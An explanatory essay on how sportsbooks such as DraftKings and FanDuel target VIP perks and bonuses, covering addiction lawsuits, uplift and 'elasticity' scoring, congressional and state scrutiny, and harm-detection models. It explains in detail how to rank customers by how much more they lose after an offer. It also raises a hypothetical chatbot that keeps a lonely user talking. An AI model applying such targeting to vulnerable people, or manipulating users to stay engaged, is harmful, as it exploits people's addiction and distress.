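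Popular Information's *New lawsuit alleges DraftKings and FanDuel are digital heroin* gives the amounts the complaint alleges. The last column is calculated from those amounts.

| Customer | Company | Staked | Lost | Share of stakes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | FanDuel | $18,500,000 | $1,520,000 | 8.2% |
| Thompson | DraftKings | $4,500,000 | $336,000 | 7.5% |
| Sage | FanDuel | $1,645,000 | $133,000 | 8.1% |
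| Sage | DraftKings | $360,000 | $42,000 | 11.7% |

Together the two men lost about 8% of what they staked, slightly less than DraftKings' 8.9% average in Massachusetts. If these figures are right, neither man was an unusually bad bettor. Their losses were large because they bet so much, and a company earns more from such customers by keeping them betting.

Thompson joined FanDuel in October 2020 to bet on the Philadelphia Eagles. He soon moved on to microbets, which are bets on small events within a game, such as the score after each possession. The suit alleges that a FanDuel host sent him hundreds of messages, a $500 bottle of champagne and tickets to games. After some losses in 2021, she gave him betting credits and wrote, "Hit a crazy one!"

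In December 2022, after further losses, a host suggested that he take a break and spend Christmas with his family. The next month, the host asked him to call about an "emergency," which was that FanDuel wanted to offer him a trip to the Super Bowl, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lawsuit accuses FanDuel, DraftKings, and the NFL*. Popular Information reports the further allegation that he had been trying to cut back and that the gift led him to bet heavily again. According to the suit, as reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer, he mortgaged his home again, sold his company and, in February 2026, lost his last $10,000 on a DraftKings parlay. He planned to kill himself, then checked into a psychiatric facility, where he was diagnosed with gambling addiction.

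Sage opened a DraftKings account in 2019 and became hooked on microbets after the company introduced them two years later. According to the suit, he borrowed $25,000 from loan sharks and $40,000 from relatives, while DraftKings hosts gave him baseball tickets and helped plan his bachelor party in Atlantic City. On March 15, 2025, he put himself on Pennsylvania's self-exclusion list. He alleges that a host kept messaging him afterward. This would be the hardest allegation in the suit to defend as ordinary customer service, because Sage had formally asked to be kept out. The messages and their dates should be easy to check if the case goes ahead.

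The companies filed their objections on July 15, 2026. FanDuel argued that courts have found no duty to protect customers from their own lawful betting, even when it is allegedly compulsive. It also wants the dispute sent to private arbitration under its terms and conditions. Both sportsbooks say the men waited too long to sue and that a free app isn't a product under product liability law, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FanDuel and DraftKings seek dismissal of lawsuit* (2026). The requests for dismissal were still pending in early September, and no ruling has been reported since.

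A federal judge dismissed similar claims against DraftKings the day before Sage and Thompson sued. In *Macek v. DraftKings*, Judge Joseph Leeson predicted that Pennsylvania's highest court would not require a casino to protect gamblers from addiction. The plaintiffs said they had trusted their VIP hosts, but Leeson found at most "arm's-length commercial transactions" (Edelstein (2026), *One Sportsbook Lawsuit Involving DraftKings Tossed, Another Gets Filed*). He ruled on what duties the law imposes and did not decide whether the hosts had behaved as the plaintiffs said.

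Sage and Thompson rely mainly on a different theory, that the apps are unreasonably dangerous products. They also claim negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *NFL, DraftKings, FanDuel Sued Over Addictive Product Designs* (2026). The negligence claim is more vulnerable to Leeson's reasoning, but a state court doesn't have to follow a federal judge's prediction about state law.

### The companies' reply and the question of host pay

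Companies say they protect VIPs from harm. FanDuel told members of Congress that it extensively reviews customers' betting history before offering them VIP status, and that it spent $158 million on responsible gaming in 2025. DraftKings' chief compliance officer told the Journal that the company is committed to "the highest standards of consumer protections and responsible gaming."

Some employees do act on warning signs. A former PointsBet host said that hosts would alert the responsible gaming department if, for example, a customer had just bet the last of their savings. After Fischer won $500,000 at PointsBet and lost nearly all of it within a day, a representative offered to help her set spending limits. But the article republished by Salinas's office also quotes Teresa Fiore, who managed responsible gaming at PointsBet from 2021 to 2023, as saying of the department, "It was just me."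 The company had several hundred thousand customers and later hired one analyst to help her.

Warnings also compete with promotions for customers' attention. *He Lost Everything Betting on Sports — Except for VIP Perks at DraftKings* (Pearson, Simani and Park, 2026) profiles Joe Early, who lost more than $100,000 and rose to DraftKings' second-highest VIP tier. DraftKings said it sent him hundreds of responsible gaming messages. Early doesn't remember any of them interrupting his betting, and suggests one reason: "You're getting pummeled with promos at the same time."

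Companies can notice trouble in their own data without relying on hosts. New Jersey has required them to look for it there since 2023, Sayre reports. The signs include spending more time betting each week, repeatedly barring oneself from an app, and betting until the account holds less than a dollar. By October 2023, about 94,000 customers had received an intervention, ranging from video tutorials to conversations about responsible gambling.

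Popular Information, citing Funt's book, reports that sportsbooks remove winning players from their VIP programs. This is evidence against a more general defense, that VIP programs only reward loyalty, as airline programs do, because such a program would let customers who bet heavily and won keep their perks. Very few limited customers in the Massachusetts data were VIPs, but this is weaker evidence because someone who can bet only $10 at a time can't bet enough to qualify.

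Whether hosts can be relied on to report harm depends partly on how companies pay them. Suppose a host earned 1% of what each customer lost. Thompson allegedly lost roughly $300,000 a year to FanDuel, so his host would earn $3,000 a year from him and would lose that income by getting his account suspended. A host on a fixed salary would lose nothing directly, although the company would still lose money. Massachusetts asked operators for the details of any commission, along with job descriptions and training manuals. Until a regulator publishes the answers, nobody outside the companies can say whether hosts lose money by following their training.

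### Questions from Congress

In July 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a FanDuel host had sent Thompson a 21-second personal video from the baseball star Bryce Harper in November 2024. Harper said he had recorded the video through a paid video service without knowing about Thompson's addiction or that FanDuel meant to use it as a VIP reward.

On August 10, Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representatives Paul Tonko and Valerie Foushee wrote to FanDuel's chief executive and demanded that the company end its VIP program. Their letter, published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), treats much of Thompson's story as fact, although no court has tested it. They also asked eight questions seeking information that the lawsuits lack, including whether FanDuel targets perks at customers who are on a losing streak or cutting back, and whether it trains hosts to form personal relationships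 to encourage gambling.

The lawmakers also asked how many VIPs had received offers after trying to cut back or close their accounts, and how many of those VIPs kept betting. The first number would show how common these offers are, but without a comparison group, the second would not show how much the offers affected whether they kept betting.

FanDuel replied on August 14 but did not directly answer many of the questions. On September 3, the lawmakers called its response "misleading and incomplete" and gave it until September 17 to answer eight questions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lawmakers accuse FanDuel of 'promoting addiction' amid battle over VIP promotions* (2026). By October, lawmakers were also seeking answers from DraftKings about its program (ReadWrite's *DraftKings VIP Program Congressional Questions*, 2026).

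### Britain's restrictions

British regulators restricted VIP programs in 2020. Sayre reports that the rules required companies to check whether customers could afford their bets and to limit bonus credits. Regulators later reported that the number of customers in VIP programs had fallen by 90%.

Such a large fall suggests either that many VIPs could not pass the new checks or that companies decided most of them weren't worth checking. An affordability check based on documents might well have stopped Fischer's bonuses, since she was paying for her gambling with personal loans and with credit cards that charged up to 33% interest.

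The 90% figure measures the fall in the number of VIPs. If the customers who stayed were the biggest spenders, the amount VIPs lose has fallen by much less. The figure also doesn't show whether the customers who left the programs now gamble less, because a company can take away someone's host and still send them automated offers.

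## Predicting who will lose more after an offer

A sportsbook can give a personal host to only a small share of its customers. Most bonuses go out automatically by email or app notification, so the company needs a rule for who gets them. Sending them to the customers who lose the most would waste money. If a rich fan loses $1,000 a month with or without a $20 bonus, each bonus costs the company $20 and doesn't increase his losses.

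### Uplift

What matters to the company is uplift, the change that an offer causes in a customer's behavior, compared with what the customer would have done without it. Measured in money, it is the expected revenue with the offer minus the expected revenue without it, given what the company knows about the customer:

uplift(x) = E[revenue | offer, x] − E[revenue | no offer, x]

Here x is the customer's record, which might include recent deposits, favorite games and the number of days since the last bet. E is the average over all customers with that record. Revenue is what the company keeps after paying for the bonus.

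Take three imaginary customers and a $20 bonus.

| Customer | Monthly revenue without the bonus | Monthly revenue with the bonus | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual bettor | $30 | $20 | −$10 |
| Bettor chasing losses | $400 | $500 | +$100 |
| Skilled bettor | −$50 | −$75 | −$25 |

A company that sends the bonus to every bettor with positive uplift will send it to the one who is chasing losses, but not to the casual bettor or the skilled one. The casual bettor would play a little more with the bonus, but not enough to cover it. The skilled bettor would use it to bet where the odds are too generous.

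The calculation includes neither addiction nor skill. The company could send the same bonuses even if it barred its analysts from recording either, because rising deposits and bets made soon after a loss would be enough to distinguish the second customer from the first.

Suppose the company has 1,000 customers: 940 casual bettors, 50 who are chasing losses and 10 skilled bettors. Giving everyone a bonus would cost the company $4,650 a month, while giving one to only the 50 chasing losses would earn it $5,000. Booking.com's promotions also lost money when everyone in a trial group got them, so Booking.com turned to targeting.

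Leaving taxes and running costs aside, the revenue in the table is the money customers lost, minus any bonus they received. The bettor who is chasing losses therefore ends the month $100 poorer with the bonus than without it. The other two would have ended it $10 and $25 richer with a bonus, but the company doesn't send them one. If a company sends bonuses only where uplift is positive, and its estimates are right, the recipients will end up with less money on average. The extra betting may be worth $100 to someone who enjoys it and can afford it, but the score would be the same for someone who can't afford it.

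Uplift measures how much more a customer loses because of an offer. A customer can have high uplift without being vulnerable. Someone with a good salary, for example, might bet more after every bonus and easily afford the losses. But vulnerable users are more easily led into harmful choices, so a company that ranks customers by uplift will tend to place them near the top unless it takes steps to remove them.

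Customers who have stopped betting can score especially high. The company expects them to lose almost nothing without an offer, so nearly everything they lose after coming back counts as uplift. Someone who has quit but would lose $150 after one free bet outranks the chasing bettor in the table. A former FanDuel employee told CBS News that the company used its data to target customers who were taking a break, according to *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026), an article on the sports news site Defector. Joe Maloney, who heads the industry's Sports Betting Alliance, replied that problem gamblers are few and that FanDuel offers tools for setting limits. That doesn't answer the employee's claim, since a person can take a break without using those tools.

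Christl's investigation found something close to an uplift score for such customers in one customer's Sky Betting and Gaming file, a "win-back" value that estimated the customer's loss at £1,190. To calculate uplift, the company would also need to know how much an offer changes the chance of a return. If a free bet raised that chance from 10% to 15%, the uplift would be 5% of £1,190, or about £60, before the cost of the free bet.

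### Estimating uplift from an experiment

Nobody can observe a single customer's uplift, because in a given month the customer either gets the bonus or doesn't. A company can estimate the average uplift for similar customers with a randomized trial like Booking.com's. If customers with records like the chasing bettor's bring in $500 on average with the bonus and $400 without it, their estimated uplift is $100.

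With hundreds of facts about each customer, few records match closely, so a company would fit statistical models to the trial data. One simple method is to train two models to predict revenue from a customer's record, the first on customers who got the bonus and the second on customers who didn't. The company then runs each new customer's record through both models, subtracts the second prediction from the first, and ranks customers by the result.

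The company can check the ranking by randomly withholding the offer from some customers, called a holdout group. If the ranking works, the difference in revenue between customers who got the bonus and similar customers who didn't will be largest among the top scorers.

Luck makes this harder in gambling than in hotel bookings. Suppose monthly revenue from bettors who are chasing losses has a standard deviation of $1,000. The company would need about 800 of them with the bonus and 800 without it for a $100 difference to be twice its standard error. It would need fewer if it counted expected losses instead of actual ones. Someone who bets $10,000 on slots that keep 5% has an expected loss of $500, whatever the machines pay that month.

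A company that skips the trial and relies on ordinary business records can misjudge the effect of a bonus. For example, hosts might give bonuses mainly to customers who are already betting heavily and will lose $500 next month regardless, while customers without bonuses lose $100. A model trained on those records could estimate that the bonus adds $400 in losses when it has no effect, and the company would then spend too much on bonuses for its heaviest bettors.

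The sports business newsletter Huddle Up reports that betting companies estimate an account's value from the moment a customer opens it, before there is any betting history. They do this partly with data from legally required identity checks. The newsletter's author interviewed professional bettors and people who had worked at large sportsbooks.

In 2019 a startup called IKASI was offering to predict for casinos which gamblers would spend or lose heavily and which incentives would keep them playing, according to Axios' *Casinos are using AI for even greater advantage* (2019). IKASI said its clients included regional casinos and a chain with more than 20 locations. Another vendor, Optimove, listed Caesars and MGM as clients for its marketing software. Silvia Kairouz, who directs an addiction research lab at Concordia University in Montreal, told Axios that such tools were "a big concern" for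 public health. Vendors' descriptions of their own products tend to be flattering, and these don't show how well the predictions worked.

### The DraftKings "elasticity" score

On September 19, 2026, The New York Times published an investigation of how DraftKings chooses customers for promotions, relying partly on named former employees. The newspaper reported that in 2023 the company had a model that scored online casino customers by how much they were expected to lose from each promotion. Customers with the highest scores got more of the bonuses, according to Tupikova's article *NYT* (2026) for the trade site iGaming Times.

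DraftKings' data scientists trained the model on historical data, and Jayden Butts, a former data analyst, described testing it on real customers. Each week the model used a customer's recent activity to calculate a score that employees called "elasticity." The company labeled customers with below-average scores "inelastic" and marked them for fewer incentives. In the passages that Defector quotes, Butts says the main question was "Is this person going to give us more than we're giving them?" If so, he said, the company would "open the floodgates."

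In economics, elasticity measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If a shop cuts a price by 10% and sells 20% more, the elasticity has a magnitude of 2. A bonus works like a price cut, so an elastic gambler, much like one with high uplift, gambles much more after getting a bonus.

Butts's question is slightly different. The answer is yes for the rich fan who loses $1,000 a month with or without a bonus, because he gives the company far more than $20, but the uplift from a $20 bonus is minus $20. Depending on how DraftKings built its model, it may have ranked customers by the change a bonus caused or only by whether they were worth more than the bonus cost. With historical data alone, DraftKings could easily have confused the two. Its tests on real customers could have separated them if it chose at random who got the offers, but Butts doesn't say in the quoted account whether it did.

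In the imaginary company with 1,000 customers, average uplift is minus $4.65. With the cutoff at the average, casual bettors at minus $10 and skilled bettors at minus $25 fall below it, and only the 50 customers who are chasing losses count as elastic. The cutoff doesn't measure what a customer can afford. If every customer doubled their losses next year, the same people would still be above it.

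The model covered casino games, where skill matters much less than in sports betting. An expert can't find generous odds on a slot machine, so the company has little need to weed out skilled players and can concentrate on who responds to a bonus. The Times found that casino games bring in a third of DraftKings' revenue, although the company can offer them in only a fraction of the places where it operates.

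Two other former employees told the newspaper they had warned that this kind of targeting could exploit problem gamblers, and that the company told them not to add protections. One possible protection is to remove customers who show signs of trouble, then rank the rest. In the imaginary company, a filter that caught 30 of the 50 bettors chasing losses would cut the monthly gain from $5,000 to $2,000. Such a filter costs the company a lot even when it affects few people, because the customers it protects are the ones who make the promotion profitable.

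The strongest part of this evidence is Butts's account of their own work. Nishar (2026), in *DraftKings Is Using AI to Supercharge the Harms of Online Behavioral Advertising*, an article for the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, states in the present tense that DraftKings is targeting likely losers in this way. But Butts is a former employee describing a model from 2023, so that account can't prove what the company does now.

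### The unfinished model for detecting harm

Another team at DraftKings used customer data to predict which customers might develop a gambling problem. Jake Shannin, a member of the team, told the Times that even simple rules gave a "better-than-guessing sense" of who would end up needing an intervention. In early 2025, the team was due to present its model to company officials, including Lori Kalani, the chief responsible gambling officer. Shannin said the meeting was canceled on the day it was scheduled. Two former employees said DraftKings had shelved two other attempts at a similar algorithm.

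Kalani said the company's leaders had made a "collective decision" against predictive technology for problem gambling because they judged that it "wasn't evidence-based" and that the existing system was a "better methodology." A company could have good reasons for such a decision. It knows exactly how much each customer lost after a bonus but has no equally clear record of who is addicted. "Better than guessing" is also a low standard for a model that might lead a company to suspend someone's account.

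The intended use of a prediction affects how many mistakes are acceptable. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 customers are heading for serious trouble, and that a model flags 70% of them and 10% of everyone else. It flags 140 people correctly and 980 wrongly, so only one flagged customer in eight is at risk. Barring all 1,120 from the app would be hard to defend, but withholding a bonus from them would be much easier, because each mistake costs a customer $20 in credits.

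Kalani's objection is therefore stronger against using the model to bar people than against using it to decide who gets promotions. It would also be more convincing if DraftKings had published a comparison of the shelved models with its existing system. Without one, outsiders can't check Shannin's claim that the model worked or Kalani's claim that it wasn't good enough.

### DraftKings' denial and its answer to Congress

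Kalani told the Times that the tools the former employees described were no different from those other companies use to market their products. This is plausible as far as the method goes, since Booking.com estimated its customers' responses to discounts in much the same way. Kalani also said that customers who bet within their means do so "for entertainment and betting for fun." This is a fair description of many customers, but a company can rely on it only if it knows which customers those are, and it can't tell that from their revenue and response to bonuses.

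In October 2026, the three Democratic lawmakers who had been questioning FanDuel about its VIP program also sent questions to DraftKings, BetMGM, Caesars, Fanatics, Kalshi and Polymarket (Tupikova, 2026, *Blumenthal Widens VIP Probe to Sportsbooks, Kalshi and Polymarket*). Kalshi and Polymarket are prediction markets, which could use uplift to find customers who trade much more after an offer.

DraftKings had replied by early November. It denied targeting customers who were likely to lose but withheld figures on losses and revenue (Tupikova, 2026, *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors*). It also said that its VIP program doesn't target problem gamblers, and described its safeguards, checks on hosts and limits on the use of AI (Mitic, 2026, *DraftKings Rejects VIP Targeting Claims in Congress Reply*).

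The denial and the former employees' accounts conflict less than they seem to. A company that ranks customers by their response to bonuses doesn't need a rule that selects people for losing or being addicted, so it could truthfully deny having one. The analysts in the imaginary company could say the same even if every bonus went to someone chasing losses. The word "target" can refer to the rule a company wrote or to the people its bonuses reach, and outsiders can check only who the bonuses reach.

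Figures on losses could help to check DraftKings' denial. If customers who got the most promotions later lost much more than similar customers who got none, the denial would be hard to maintain. If the difference was small, or if few of the heavy recipients showed signs of trouble, DraftKings would have a good defense. A company may have ordinary commercial reasons to keep revenue figures private, but because DraftKings withheld them, the lawmakers couldn't test its statement.

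### The lawsuits

Within two weeks of the Times report, DraftKings customers filed a proposed class action, *Vest v. DraftKings*, in federal court in Massachusetts. A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of many with the same complaint. The customers allege that DraftKings uses AI to identify vulnerable gamblers who tend to lose and then entices them with promotions (Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges*).

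The suit's legal argument is narrower than that accusation. *DraftKings AI Lawsuit Over Targeted Gambling Promotions* (Levine, 2026) explains that the customers say DraftKings promised in its privacy notice to use their data for responsible play, then broke that promise by using the data to target extra offers at people likely to lose more. As of October 5, 2026, the court had not certified a class, so the suit still formally represented only the people who filed it.

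*Macek v. DraftKings* failed because a federal judge found no duty to protect gamblers from addiction. Relying on the notice may help the customers avoid that problem, because a company with no general duty to protect its customers can still be bound by what it tells them about their data. The customers will probably have to show that the notice amounted to a promise, that the model affected the offers they received, and that they lost money as a result. DraftKings could answer that a company may use the same data for both marketing and protecting people.

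Working out how much an offer cost someone also means estimating uplift. Someone who lost $500 after a bonus might have lost $400 without it, in which case the bonus cost them $100. If DraftKings ran randomized trials of its promotions, the results would be the best evidence of how the offers affected customers, so the people suing the company have an obvious reason to ask for them.

Baltimore had made a broader accusation against DraftKings and FanDuel on April 3, 2025, more than 17 months before the Times report. The city claims in its suit that the companies' algorithms were designed to create problem gamblers. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalog of harms attributed to AI, lists the systems at issue as a sports-betting personalization algorithm and a machine-learning system for predictive targeting. It names people with gambling disorders and Baltimore residents as the alleged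 victims, and cites a federal court document from the case dated November 10, 2025.

The claim that companies designed an algorithm to create problem gamblers is much stronger than the claim that they ranked people by their response to a bonus. The first suggests that the companies wanted addiction, whereas a company using an uplift score can send bonuses to addicted customers without wanting them to be addicted. The former employees' accounts fit the weaker claim better, but they also describe staff warning the company about the danger. A company that continues after such a warning can't say it didn't foresee the result.

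### How regulators have responded

By early October 2026, Massachusetts was investigating DraftKings' use of AI and Maine regulators were monitoring it, according to ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI* (2026). The company denied wrongdoing. Massachusetts officials were also considering how to oversee such systems (ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI Gambling Promotions Lawsuit*, 2026).

Louisiana has put more pressure on the company. Its Gaming Control Board met on October 15 to discuss the Times report and ProPublica's account of a reporter who bet like a problem gambler, which a state gambling official called "very troubling." The board put off renewing DraftKings' five-year license and gave it a four-month permit while investigators look into the issues (Pearson, 2026, *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings*). If the permit began that day, it will expire in mid-February 2027. DraftKings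 has a stronger reason to hand over its records when its license depends on the outcome than when it is answering a letter from members of Congress.

Ohio's regulators have proposed a rule that would limit when a betting app can send advertisements to customers who have opted into responsible gaming tools. Pearson notes that DraftKings kept sending the ProPublica reporter promotions that encouraged more betting after the reporter had turned such tools on.

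The proposed rule uses a signal that customers give on purpose, so nobody has to predict who is addicted. It does nothing for someone who is chasing losses and has never set a limit. It could also give companies a reason to make the tools less prominent. The imaginary company would lose $100 a month for each bettor chasing losses who turned one on and so stopped receiving bonuses.

New York's October 2026 proposal would bar gambling offers tailored by AI. Its effect would depend on what counts as AI. An analyst with a spreadsheet could sort customers into a few dozen groups, compare each group's losses with and without a bonus, and send offers to much the same people as a machine-learning model would. A ban that covered only machine-learning models would make the targeting less precise but wouldn't end it.

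The Electronic Frontier Foundation wants to go much further and ban all behavioral advertising, which means personalizing ads with data about the people who see them. Nishar repeats the group's call and describes DraftKings' targeting as a form of such advertising. The ban would cover both the spreadsheet and the model, but it would also cover personalized offers that don't threaten anyone's savings, such as a hotel discount. A narrower rule could forbid gambling companies from choosing who gets a bonus based on how much more money each customer is likely to lose after getting it. To enforce that rule, a regulator would have to see what a company's scores predict and who receives its offers.

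## What makes a user vulnerable

A company can rank its customers by uplift without asking whether any of them is vulnerable. Protecting vulnerable users requires finding out whether a person is easier to influence than usual and whether the resulting choices harm them. Companies mostly measure other things, such as skill, hours of use, spending and years as a customer, which aren't enough to determine either.

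### Four cases

A wealthy bettor with no skill who loses $10,000 a month for fun isn't vulnerable, even after years of loyalty to one sportsbook, because the losses do no harm.

A user in trouble can look like one who can afford to lose. Lee Gibson, a property tycoon, lost about £1.5 million on Betfair's betting exchange between 2009 and 2019, and Betfair's VIP team managed his account for much of that time (Cooley, *Gaming Industry Does Not Owe General Duty of Care to Customers*). He displayed his wealth, seemed able to afford his bets and hid a moderate gambling disorder (Clifford Chance, 2025). When he later sued to recover his losses, both expert witnesses found that he had a disorder, but the High Court held that Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known about it (CMS, *High Court dismisses claim against Betfair*).

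Skill doesn't rule out vulnerability either. Suppose an expert bettor wins 54% of bets at odds of 1.95, a real advantage, but is addicted and stakes half the account balance every time. A win multiplies the balance by 1.475 and a loss halves it. After 50 bets with 27 wins, the expected number, $10,000 has shrunk to about $43. Staking 5% each time with the same record would leave about $10,760. A sportsbook that limited the expert's stakes because of their skill would reduce the damage by accident, unless it also offered them casino games.

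Vulnerability can be temporary. Someone who usually reads contracts and compares prices may, in the week after a parent dies, agree to an expensive funeral package or gamble at three in the morning to avoid lying awake. Nothing in their earlier record would have predicted this, and a month later they may be as careful as before, but data about that week could stay on a company's servers for years.

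The hardest case is a lonely person who talks to a chatbot for hours a day and says it helps. The hours alone are weak evidence of vulnerability, since people spend as long on novels. What the person says is better evidence than a usage log, but it isn't conclusive. Kavita Fischer, for example, told her DraftKings host that she was gambling within her budget. It also matters whether the person could stop and what the chatbot leads them to do. If they feel calmer and still see their friends, this is just heavy use. But if the company doubled the price, or the chatbot answered every goodnight with a reason to keep talking, they might accept what someone less lonely would refuse. They could be vulnerable to this one company and still make sound decisions elsewhere.

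### Fixed groups and passing states

An older approach defines vulnerability by group. Children, very old people, people with certain disabilities and people in poverty count as vulnerable, and everyone else is assumed able to look after themselves. European consumer law partly follows this approach when it singles out consumers by age, infirmity or credulity. Groups are easy to write into a rule, and a company can check a date of birth without monitoring anyone's behavior.

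But they fit the four cases badly. The addicted expert and the bereaved person could both be 40, healthy and well paid, while a retired accountant of 80 might be harder to fool than either. Poverty fits only partly. A $200 loss does far more harm to someone with $300 in the bank than to a rich person, but having little money doesn't necessarily make someone easier to talk into the bet.

The legal scholar Ryan Calo argued in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014) that companies with enough data can find each consumer's weaknesses and the moments when those weaknesses are strongest. In one of his examples, a person who is trying not to snack gets a text from the nearest doughnut shop just when they are least able to resist. On this account, anyone can become vulnerable, even someone who belongs to no protected group, and the seller may be the first to notice.

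Helberger, Sax, Strycharz and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, argue that all users of digital markets have a standing vulnerability, because the company designs what they see, watches how they react and adjusts the design. They distinguish this standing vulnerability from the moments when it becomes actual. A system can also cause such moments. If a sportsbook sends a bonus after every bad night, a customer may learn to expect one and find it harder to stop after the next loss. The philosophers Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds (2014), in *Vulnerability*, use the term "pathogenic" for vulnerability that a bad relationship or institution creates.

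One objection to calling everyone vulnerable is that a company with ten support staff can't then use the label to decide whom to call first. Separating actual vulnerability from general exposure partly answers this, but someone then has to detect who is actually vulnerable. That means watching people closely, which produces the same information a company would need to exploit them.

Courts also have trouble with temporary states such as compulsion, which companies can record far less reliably than clicks. According to MLex's *Sky Betting & Gaming wins appeal overturning UK ruling* (2026), the Court of Appeal held that judges must assess consent to marketing emails by what the user clearly did, whatever their state of mind.

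For adults, the four cases favor treating vulnerability as a state, with group membership as a useful clue. For children, group membership is also useful because the same rule can apply to all of them without monitoring each one for signs of vulnerability.

### How harm-detection models work

To build a harm-detection model, a company needs examples of customers who came to harm. It might use customers who excluded themselves, whose questionnaire answers indicated a gambling problem, or whom staff judged to be at risk. These are all imperfect proxies for harm. In the first quarter of 2025, 0.2% of FanDuel's registered Massachusetts accounts took a timeout, according to the company's *Q1 2025 Sports Wagering Report* (2025). A model trained to predict timeouts would learn little about people who are in trouble but never take one.

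The model learns which patterns of deposits, bets and visits tended to come before the harm, and gives each current customer a score. The company then chooses a threshold above which it will act. A lower threshold identifies more people in trouble but also produces more false alarms.

Murch and colleagues (2023), in *Using machine learning to retrospectively predict self-reported gambling problems in Quebec*, tested models that predict gambling problems from account data. They used 9,145 customers of a government-owned gambling site who had also filled in a questionnaire about their gambling. When comparing a random customer whose answers indicated a problem with a random customer whose answers didn't, the best model gave the first a higher score about 84% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The account data is clearly useful, but a company has to decide about customers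 one at a time, and a model that ranks pairs well can still raise many false alarms.

The speed of the response also matters. The British gambling operator Entain used to score customers on fixed warning signs, such as raising bets to chase losses. It passed high scorers to a compliance officer, who often didn't look at the case until days later. Kahn (2021), in *Can A.I. prevent gambling addiction?*, describes the replacement Entain was then testing, which could suggest a break while the customer was still betting and impose a 24-hour block on anyone who ignored the warnings. Entain wanted to show that the analytics it used to customize its apps could also discourage problem gambling.

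FanDuel's Real-Time Check-In, launched in 2025, looks for a narrower sign: deposits that are unusually large for the customer. It forecasts each customer's daily deposits from past deposits, withdrawals, bonuses and play. If a deposit exceeds the upper end of the forecast, the app suggests a lower amount. If it exceeds the forecast by a larger multiple, the customer must lower the deposit or set a limit. FanDuel's parent company, Flutter, based it on a tool that its Australian brand launched in 2022, according to InterGame. Cory Fox, a FanDuel executive, called erratic deposits "a blinking warning light" in InGame's *FanDuel Turns To Machine Learning For New Responsible Gambling Tool*.

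Because the check compares customers with their own past, it could flag the bereaved person who suddenly deposits ten times the usual amount without flagging the wealthy bettor. It would be worse at catching slow escalation. Someone who deposits 5% more each week will be depositing more than 12 times as much after a year, but each increase may fall within the range of a forecast that keeps updating. The check could also miss deposits provoked by bonuses, because a model that learns from bonus data that people deposit more after a bonus may predict those deposits.

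Fox hoped to collect data showing that the check helped. FanDuel's *Response to Senator Blumenthal and Representatives Foushee and Tonko's Request for Information* (2026), sent more than a year later, describes the tool but gives no results. The company could measure the effect by withholding the check from a random group of users and comparing their later deposits with those of users who get it, as a marketing team would test a bonus.

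A marketing team could also use the same signals:

| Signal | As a reason to warn | As a reason to send an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit far above the customer's norm | May be losing control | Ready to spend more |
| Canceled withdrawal | May be unable to stop | Money still available to bet |
| Bigger bets after a loss | Chasing losses | Responding strongly to play |
| Return after a long break | May have failed to quit | Worth winning back |

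The data and the model could be the same in both columns, with the company's goal determining how it treats the user. When the ProPublica reporter spent a night chasing losses, DraftKings invited the reporter to audition for its VIP program. According to the AI Incident Database, Baltimore's lawsuit alleges that DraftKings and FanDuel deliberately sought out people with signs of gambling disorder.

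FanDuel told lawmakers that it guards against this by checking a customer's responsible gaming notes before it considers their betting behavior for a VIP invitation. It also said that its hosts earn salaries that don't depend on how much their customers bet. But checking the notes first helps only if someone has already recorded the problem.

### Luke Ashton and Betfair

Luke Ashton, a 40-year-old British man, died by suicide in April 2021. The coroner, Cartwright (2023), found in *Luke Ashton* that he had had a gambling disorder since at least 2019 and that it contributed to his decision to take his own life. Betfair, where he gambled, had rated him a low-risk customer.

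Ashton's account showed signs that he was vulnerable. He had at times excluded himself from some products and set limits on his deposits and losses. In his last 10 to 12 weeks, his time online, deposits and losses all rose. In the month before his death, he lost about £5,500 in about 1,000 bets, more than 30 a day, according to The Independent's *Betfair 'failed to adequately protect' gambler who took own life* (2026). Betfair's only response was to email him about its protection tools. The coroner found that Betfair should have done more and had missed opportunities that might possibly have changed the outcome.

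The Irish News (2023) reported that the coroner was "perplexed" by the algorithm's failure to flag Ashton. It failed partly because Betfair judged his gambling against the average for its customers, and by that standard even his last weeks did not look exceptional. A company that takes much larger sums from its VIPs may see nothing unusual in a loss of £5,500. A comparison with Ashton's own past might have worked better, since his gambling had intensified. But even a tool like FanDuel's might only have prompted him to choose a lower deposit.

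His widow, Annie Ashton, sued Betfair for negligence. Her lawyers argued that the company had created or perpetuated the risk through an addictive product, inducements and free bets, according to Claims Journal's *UK's Betfair Fighting Landmark Lawsuit on Duty of Care to Gamblers* (2026). This resembles the idea that a system can induce vulnerability. Betfair denied the claims, arguing that the law doesn't make bookmakers liable for customers' voluntary choices. It also said that it had sophisticated safety procedures and that her husband had a history of mental health problems. That history might weaken the claim that gambling caused his death, but if Betfair knew of it at the time, it was also a reason to take more care.

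*High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the court dismissed the claim in November 2026 and refused to turn the regulator's code into a duty of care. In *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026), Bethan Lloyd, a partner at the law firm Wiggin, says the ruling matters mainly because it narrows when a court can hold that an operator knew about a customer's disorder. If liability depends on such knowledge, a company that gets better at detecting disorders takes on a legal risk, because it will know about more of them.

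The Gambling Commission has not punished Betfair over the case either. According to *Gambling reform campaigner Annie Ashton files legal challenge to Gambling Commission's decision* (2025), a statement by the family's solicitors, Leigh Day, the commission first declined to act in March 2024, partly because it had already placed Betfair in special measures from January to June 2021. Betfair was therefore under special measures when Luke Ashton died. The commission withdrew its decision after admitting that it hadn't considered the coroner's findings, then declined to act again in November 2024.

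### The cost of wrong flags

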